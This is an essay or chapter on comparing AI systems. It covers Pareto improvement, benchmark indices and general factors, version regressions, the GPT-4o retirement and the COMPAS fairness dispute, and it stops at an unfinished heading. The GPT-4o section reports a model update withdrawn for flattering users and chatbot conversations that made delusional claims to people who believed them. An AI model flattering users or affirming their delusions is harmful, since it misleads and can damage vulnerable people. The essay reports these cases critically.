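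We could rule out contrived machines and insist on an ordinary programming language. This would avoid the most absurd rankings, but it isn't clear what makes a machine natural. We could say it is the simplest one, but simplicity also depends on the language we measure it in. Even among ordinary languages, the choice could still change which of two agents with similar scores ranks higher.

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is *Pareto optimal* over the class of all computable environments, a result that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that choose different actions at some point, there is an environment that pays full reward forever after the first policy's choice and nothing after the second's, so the second can't do at least as well as the first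 in every environment. A brilliant chess program, for example, is not better in every environment than one that always resigns, because some environment rewards resigning.

Therefore no system can be "better at everything" if "everything" means all possible tasks, but a system can be better at everything on a particular list. Version 3 of the spam filter, for example, was a *Pareto improvement* on version 1, meaning that it was better by at least one standard in a given set and worse by none. That list had only two items, missed spam and blocked legitimate mail. Such a claim is more impressive when the list is longer, but someone still has to choose what goes on the list.

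Universal intelligence isn't neutral between people either. It takes each environment's rewards as given, so two people who want different things from the same mail filter correspond to two environments, with the same messages but different rewards. The environment with the shorter program gets more weight. Suppose one person wants every message containing a link blocked, and another wants advertising blocked, except from two shops until she finds a sofa. The second person's wishes take more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the weight they get.

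### One scale for many benchmarks

In practice, it may make little difference which tasks we count if systems that do better at one of the tasks people actually set also do better at the rest.

Most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric that represents some task or set of abilities and that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models that are good at one kind of test are usually good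 at others.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to produce a single score for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They then assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

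score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Nobody has to say in advance which benchmarks are hard. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. This is useful because developers' best models soon score near 100% on most benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish new models.

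Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Between a model at 140 on the index and one at 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope means it separates models near that difficulty much more sharply.

The numbers are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. On that scale, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 when it took first place, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. An Epoch AI page from September 2026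 lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167.

The index also predicts *time horizons*, which Ho and colleagues didn't use to build it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon as the time a person needs for tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. When they repeated the exercise with each of the 18 individual benchmarks for which they had enough data, the median was 62%, so the index, which combines many tests, predicted time horizons better than most single tests did.

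This supports the view that AI progress is real and broad, and we can strengthen the argument. If a new model scores higher than an old one on every benchmark in a set, it comes out ahead however people weight those benchmarks, as with version 3 of the spam filter. We should expect something close to this when the gap on the index is large. By the formula, a model that rises from 150 to 167 on the index goes from 59% to 85% on WeirdML and from 72% to 99% on ARC-AGI. People who disagree about standards can still agree that GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than GPT-4.

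A gap of only one point, like the one between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, implies a difference of at most about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, so a modest difference in what the two models are good at could reverse their order on either test.

### How much does one factor explain?

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain this. Statisticians can find the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this combination usually captures 40% to 60% of the variation in human tests. If five tests had nothing in common, it would capture only about 20%.

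The figures for AI models are higher. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, all strongly related to the factor. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and advanced science.

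Even in creative work, models' scores largely vary together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variation. To check whether this factor was just general reasoning ability, the researchers removed the variation predictable from scores on letter-string analogies, which are puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?" One factor still explained 76.8% of what remained. But a single type of puzzle is a narrow measure of reasoning, so the creativity factor may still contain a good deal of general capability.

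The passage of time explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but far from all of it. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. To test how much this matters, Krakauer subtracted the average trend over time from each benchmark, leaving only how far each model was ahead of or behind others of its date. The common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

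Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later models, many of which work through a problem at length before answering. But the last group contained only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

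His other evidence for specialisation needs more careful interpretation. After he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. The average would be about the same without any specialisation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the five tests have equal variation left over, their average correlation has to be −0.25. The positive correlations that remained between competition maths and advanced science (0.59) and between school maths and programming (0.53) are more informative.

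Other studies have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models in which Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Even Ilić and Gignac's best model had a second, smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *ADELE technical blog* takes the conflict between one factor and three as a sign that the data don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, which include having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

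Some benchmarks fit the common scale badly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component in the scores that is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at *agentic* tasks, which require a series of steps carried out on their own, but worse at vision and maths.

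Such differences matter most between close competitors. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed results for several leading models. GPT-6 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 65.5% to 61.2% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2. Gemini 4 Carbon won by 53.9% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. A software firm and an insurance office could reasonably choose different models, and a general ranking would not show that either had chosen wrongly.

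### Who chose the tests, and whose interests do they cover?

The high correlations may also reflect the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% as evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of current evaluation, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Researchers who keep writing exam-like questions with checkable answers will probably keep finding that the same models answer them well. They would need to test quite different things to learn whether the pattern holds more widely.

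According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI chooses benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for the best models. It leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, whose ratings come from comparing models with each other, because the index's formula needs a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. When it launched the index, Epoch AI said it planned to let users who disagreed with its selection choose their own benchmarks.

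The spacing of the scale is also a choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. In both cases, the equal intervals come from the statistical model. Epoch AI says a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion to the index.

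A better selection of tests could deal with some of these problems, but it wouldn't show that people's interests agree. The correlations show only that models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. Suppose five successive versions of a mail filter catch 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of advertising, fraud and malware alike. The three scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation. If the same versions lose 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of a clinic's appointment reminders, every update is worse for the clinic, but none of the three tests measures this loss.

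Adding the clinic's test, the delivery of reminders, as a fourth test wouldn't change the statistician's main result. Delivery falls in exact proportion to the rise in the other scores, so one factor would still explain 100% of the variation among the four tests, with a negative loading for delivery. The general factors in the AI studies come from tests on which a higher score means that the model did what the person setting the task wanted, and the people who receive that work didn't set any of the tests.

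## Gains on average that are losses for some users

People can agree on the tests and the metric and still disagree about an update, because an average doesn't show who gets the gain. Suppose a shop tests two versions of its customer-service chatbot on the same 100 questions, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. It could have happened like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
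|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The new version correctly answers eight questions that the old one got wrong, so its *gross improvement* is eight. It also gets five questions wrong that the old one got right. Each of these is a *regression*, or negative flip. The accuracy figures show only the *net improvement*, which is eight minus five, or three.

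A rise from 90% to 93% could also mean that the new version fixed three old errors and broke nothing, or that it fixed all ten old errors and made seven new ones. The shop has to compare the two versions question by question to find out which happened.

Whether an update leaves any customer worse off depends on whose questions it now gets wrong. Suppose it gets five questions out of 100 wrong that the previous version answered correctly. If 100 customers asked one question each, five of them are worse off, so the update is not a Pareto improvement. If ten customers asked ten questions each, the losses could fall on people who gained at least as many correct answers on their other questions, and nobody would end up with fewer than before. But all five losses could also fall on one customer, who would go from ten correct answers to five.

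### Regressions between versions of language models

Developers of *language models*, the systems that write a chatbot's replies, usually announce a new version with its average scores. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked at individual answers instead. In five of the updates they studied, the new version raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on 500 programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those same tasks. On a question about the loudest animal on Earth, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

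Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. Sheng and Lu found that regressions on multiple-choice questions clustered where the old version had low confidence in its answer. The pattern was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with luck more directly by putting each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to each version ten times. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by more than the versions' own inconsistency would explain. Accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3, but while Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions, it did reliably worse on 254. The median shift on these questions was nine answers in ten.

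The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen 3 declined in law but improved in economics, physics and psychology, while an update to Meta's Llama 3 declined in physics. A law student and an economist who both switched to Qwen 3 could therefore have truthfully reported opposite results.

Cacioli tested only two updates, both to models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and the balance of gains and losses may be different in larger models. Asking each question repeatedly also showed that single answers are an unreliable measure of change. For the Llama update, about a quarter of the questions whose single answers flipped showed no reliable change, and comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that did. Sheng and Lu's counts are rough because they rest on one answer per question.

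### Why a more accurate system can be a worse partner

A regression can do more harm than a fix does good, because people learn where a system fails and work around it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions about them than before.

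Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

For the shop's chatbot, the score is 85/90, or 94.4%. The remaining 5.6% is what Sheng and Lu call the *negative flip rate*.

A high score doesn't rule out serious harm to one group. Suppose the doctor's new system makes two errors per 100 patients, both on elderly patients whom the old system got right. It still scores 97.9%, because it keeps 93 of the old system's 95 correct predictions. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a *locally compatible* update, which makes no new errors on the cases where a particular user trusts the system. A new error on a case that the user always checks by hand does her no harm.

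In an experiment to test whether incompatible updates hurt users, online workers played a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Each worker judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its verdict earned nothing on average. But its errors followed a pattern, such as getting every blue square wrong, and workers who learned the pattern could make money.

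After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Some workers got a compatible update, whose errors all lay within the old pattern. Others got an incompatible update, which also failed on objects Marvin used to get right. Teams with the compatible update did better than teams that kept the old, less accurate version, but teams with the incompatible update did worse, because the workers had to learn a new pattern.

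The payments explain how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly which 20% of objects Marvin gets wrong earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. If she learned the new version's errors just as well, she would earn 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents, so the extra accuracy is worth at most 0.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the new version's errors fall on objects where she has learned to trust Marvin. If she carries on as before, she accepts correct verdicts on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, 3 cents less than with the old version. If she takes 20 objects to learn the new pattern, she needs another 300 to make up the loss.

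The researchers chose a heavy penalty for errors to imitate medicine and other high-stakes work. With a lighter penalty or a longer game, the more accurate version could lead to better team results. The experiment shows that accuracy can rise while a team's results fall, but not how often this happens outside a game.

Ordinary training does little to prevent it, since the training objective takes no account of what the old version got right. When Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict hospital deaths from 200 examples and another from 5,000, the second was better at telling apart patients who died and patients who survived, but it kept only 40% of the first one's correct predictions. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

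new objective = L + λD.

L is the usual penalty for errors, and D is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old version got right. If λ is 1, an error on one of those examples is penalized twice as much as an error on any other. In the tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing very little accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing more.

Developers can also cap the number of regressions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that requires the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. If the limit is zero, any gain in accuracy is a Pareto improvement across the tested cases. A developer who instead penalizes each regression accepts those that bring a large enough gain in accuracy elsewhere.

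Software developers who build on a language model adapt to it much as the doctor does, by rewording their instructions until they work. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes moving a company's search application to newer models, quotes OpenAI's advice that instructions written for other models might not work immediately with GPT-4.1. The new model followed instructions more literally and inferred less of what the writer had left out. That is a gain for someone building a new application, but an existing application that relied on those inferences may break.

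### When every available system fails the same people

The value of a fix also depends on what other systems are available. Suppose three companies are hiring from the same ten excellent candidates. If all three wrongly reject the same two people, each company has an error rate of 20% and those two people get no offers. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, the error rates are the same but everyone gets an offer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce *systemic failure*, in which every available system gets a person's case wrong.

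Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify the sentiment of texts, the emotions on faces and spoken commands. Other researchers had tested three companies' systems on each of the same eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. Toups and colleagues counted a system as improved if its accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. They then checked which of the cases it had got wrong in the first year it got right in the second.

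Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on a set of 12,000 texts by 2.5 percentage points. Of the texts it got wrong in 2020, 36.7% were systemic failures, meaning that Baidu's and Google's systems also got them wrong. Only 11.6% of the texts it fixed were systemic failures, while nearly two thirds were texts that both competitors already classified correctly. The system fixed 78 systemic failures but created 78 new ones, so it made no net improvement on them.

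These figures also show that a net gain can include many new errors. If 78 texts were 11.6% of the fixes, there were about 670 fixes. The net gain was 303 texts, so Amazon's system must have failed on about 370 that it used to get right.

Other systems followed a similar pattern. On average, systemic failures made up 27% of the cases that an improving system could have fixed but only about 10% of those it did fix. One explanation is that all the systems fail on the hardest cases, which are also the hardest to fix. Toups and colleagues found some support for this: systemic failures were more common on faces whose expressions human judges disagreed about, though they also occurred on faces that nearly all the judges labelled the same way. Whatever the cause, someone whose speech no voice assistant can recognize gains nothing when one assistant improves only on speech that others already recognize.

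The study covers systems that predate today's chatbots, and it examines texts in a dataset rather than people. Someone who can't easily leave Amazon also still benefits when Amazon fixes an error that its competitors fixed years ago. But the study gives a reason to doubt that the benefits of successive updates eventually reach everyone.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from people who had lost a way of working and others who felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on for their work. According to ITPro's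 *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*, he also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had the warmth and support for creative work that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure shows that a small share of users chose GPT-4o, but not how much it mattered to them or how many would have chosen it if it had still been the default. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so 0.1% could be 700,000 people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

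*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first withdrawal. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a public campaign, so we can't infer from the percentages how ChatGPT's users in general felt.

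Wu's larger study covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. The people posting were also campaigners, and Wu used another AI model to sort the posts.

If we take these users at their word, they lost something good. They had built working habits around GPT-4o or relied on it for comfort, and a higher benchmark score didn't replace either. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called the earlier model "a friend of my heart" and asked to be able to choose it again.

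But the attachment itself may have been bad for some of them. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering, and it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 published ChatGPT conversations, which found dozens where the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. This is evidence that some conversations were harmful, but the conversations start a year before GPT-4o came out, and the analysis can't show how common such harm was among people who wanted to keep the model.

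In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about distress or companionship, five times each, and had an AI system score the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The differences were much larger in some conversations. Early in one with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In one about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

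So even on safety alone, the newer model was not a Pareto improvement. The study also doesn't show that users imagined their loss. It tested GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5, and a score for empathetic wording may not measure what users valued, which for some was the chatbot staying the same from day to day.

Both accounts can be true, even of the same person, because "worse off" can mean getting less of what one wants or having a worse life. The retirement left many people worse off in the first sense. To tell whether it did in the second, we would need to know how they were doing some months later, and none of these studies followed users to find out.

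### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Hardly any update to a system with millions of users could pass the Pareto test, because an update fails if it makes even one user worse off. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change is a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement* if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

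Suppose 999 out of 1,000 users each value a new model at $1, and the remaining user would need $500 to make up for losing the old one. The winners gain $999 in total, so they could pay her $500 and have $499 left, and replacing the old model passes the test. If she would need $2,000, it fails. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% matches the share of losers in this example, but we can't tell from it which case applies.

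The usual objection is that the users who gain don't actually compensate those who lose. The user who lost something worth $500 to her is just as badly off whether or not the others could have compensated her. It would be more accurate to say that the change *could have been made into* an improvement for everyone.

If losses fell on different people each time a system changed, everyone could gain more than they lost over many changes. A defender of average gains could then argue against compensating people for every change, on the grounds that it would cost too much. But the losses may keep falling on the same people. Toups and colleagues found that systems improved least on the cases that every system was already failing, and new versions could also keep disappointing people who use a system in unusual ways.

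The test also depends on putting a price on the loss, and that price can depend on what people already have. Suppose the company can run only one of the two models, and the user who loves the old one would want $1,500 to give it up but could afford only $300 to get it back. While she still has it, replacing it fails the test, because the others' $999 gain is less than $1,500. Once it is gone, bringing it back also fails, because the $300 she could pay is less than the $999 the others would lose. The test therefore favours whichever model is already in place. Her preference would also count for more if she were richer, because she could pay more to get the old model back.

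Companies can compensate users without money. OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to try to give GPT-4o's users some of what they had lost. But a friendlier version of another model may not compensate people who wanted GPT-4o itself.

### Keeping old versions available

If a company keeps the old version running alongside the new one at the same price, users who prefer the old version lose nothing and everyone else can upgrade. This comes close to a Pareto improvement for people who choose which version they use, and it gives them time to adapt. Platformer argues that companies should give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm, and should look for ways to keep old models online longer.

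Developers who build on a model need that time as well. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications moved away from models that their providers were shutting down. For OpenAI's models, something had broken in 19% of the moves made after the shutdown and 4% of those made before it. For Anthropic's, the figures were 63% and 42%, while for Google's there was little difference. In about 8% of all confirmed moves, the application failed without notifying its users, as when one that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

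However, running old models costs money. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, Altman said another old model, GPT-4.5, used "a lot of GPUs", the chips that run these systems. If a company spreads that cost over all its customers, those who never use the old version are slightly worse off.

Companies also have to decide which old version to keep. After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI still offered it through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. But Wu points out that the latest fixed copy there dated from November 2024, and that OpenAI had never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT's users knew. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that GPT-4o will leave the API too, on 14 January 2027.

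Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so that others could run the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes one such proposal. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model, but OpenAI couldn't take them back if the model proved harmful. More generally, better evidence that attachment to a model is bad for people weakens the case for keeping that model available to them.

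Another option is to run both versions and send each request to the one more likely to get it right. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest apparent risk of regression back to the old version. This clearly helped in only one of three examples, where it raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the regressions it repaired did not clearly outweigh the correct answers from the new version that it gave up.

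None of these arrangements helps people who don't choose which version is used. An elderly patient whose doctor's system has started making mistakes about people her age can't go back to the old version, because the doctor or the hospital makes that decision.

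## One party's gain as another party's loss

The elderly patient and her doctor both want the hospital's system to predict correctly, and the update hurts her only because its errors happen to fall on people her age. But when people judge a system by different standards, an update can make it better for one party and worse for another even if it works exactly as its developer intended.

The parties affected by a system may weigh its errors differently, as a judge and a defendant do. They may want outcomes that can't both happen, like two musicians who want the same place on a playlist. Or the system may succeed by beating someone, as a bargaining program does. It helps to know which of these is behind a dispute, because more accurate predictions can ease a disagreement about errors, but a better bargaining program makes things worse for whoever bargains with it.

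### The COMPAS dispute

When deciding on bail, parole and sentencing, some American courts use *risk scores*, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool developed by the company Northpointe. They compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did in the two years after being scored, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises their evidence. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants.

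Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that label reoffended. Chouldechova confirmed both findings using data for 6,150 defendants.

ProPublica and Northpointe had counted different people. ProPublica looked at the defendants who had not reoffended and asked how many of them COMPAS had labelled high risk, a question that matters to a defendant who won't reoffend. Northpointe looked at the defendants labelled high risk and asked how many reoffended, which is what a judge reading the label wants to know.

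Chouldechova showed that one formula links the two answers. It uses four quantities:

- The *base rate*, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The *miss rate*, *m*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- The *precision*, *v*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.

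In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − *m*) of them high risk. For each of these people, (1 − *v*)/*v* others have the label but don't reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

In Chouldechova's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people with those base rates:

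| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 306 | 234 |
| People who don't reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% |

The developer could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 25.6% only by letting the miss rate or precision differ between the groups. If precision stays at 60%, the first group's miss rate rises from 40% to 63%. If a better tool could keep the miss rate at 40%, 71% of the people labelled high-risk in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second.

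Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
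- *Balance for the negative class*: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let the average score be *x* for people who reoffend and *y* for people who don't. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

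Both groups share *x* and *y* but have different values of *p*, so the equation can hold for both only if 1 − *x* + *y* is zero. Then *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. The same limit applies to a judge who estimates risks without software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

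The harm a false positive does depends on how courts use the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. If these are one year and three years in prison, the false positive rates in the table mean that people who would not have reoffended serve almost four months longer on average in the first group than in the second. But some authorities use risk scores to decide who should get help staying out of trouble, in which case a false positive may benefit someone.

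As with the spam filter, people may disagree about how much each error matters. Suppose a county lowers its cutoff for a high-risk label, which catches 60 more reoffenders and wrongly labels 100 more people. If the two errors are equally bad, the change is a loss. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Even at 2.6, catching 60 more reoffenders outweighs the 100 false positives, by 156 to 100. If the label brings a penalty, though, the 100 people who wrongly receive it are worse off whichever figure the county uses.

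### Do conflicting metrics mean conflicting values?

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a formal trade-off between metrics need not be a conflict between the values they are meant to represent. He discusses the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. He doesn't directly address the results about risk scores, but much of his argument applies to them too, so those results don't by themselves show that courts must choose between treating defendants fairly and giving judges reliable information.

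An apparent loss of accuracy may result from a metric that rests on a poor proxy. Fazelpour describes a healthcare case in which spending on a patient was used as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to Black patients' needs. Making such a system's predictions fairer to Black patients could make it less accurate at predicting spending but more accurate about need.

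The base rates in the COMPAS dispute could have a similar problem. Courts can't observe every crime, so researchers rely on records such as arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people in one group for the same conduct, policing accounts for part of the difference between 51% and 39% and part of the difference in false positive rates.

Fazelpour also points out that a model is usually only one part of a decision. People may do better with a less accurate model whose errors they know, as in the game with the AI assistant Marvin, and a judge's biases may add to the model's or offset them. The effects can also change over time. A bank that approves more loans for a disadvantaged group may score better on a fairness metric this year, but if many of the new borrowers default, their damaged credit records could leave the group worse off.

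The algebra holds however a court defines reoffending. If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal precision and equal miss rates will have unequal false positive rates. Fazelpour accepts that some tensions between values are real and that looking more closely can reveal new ones. His argument is a reason to check where the numbers came from before deciding what to give up.

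### Lenders and applicants

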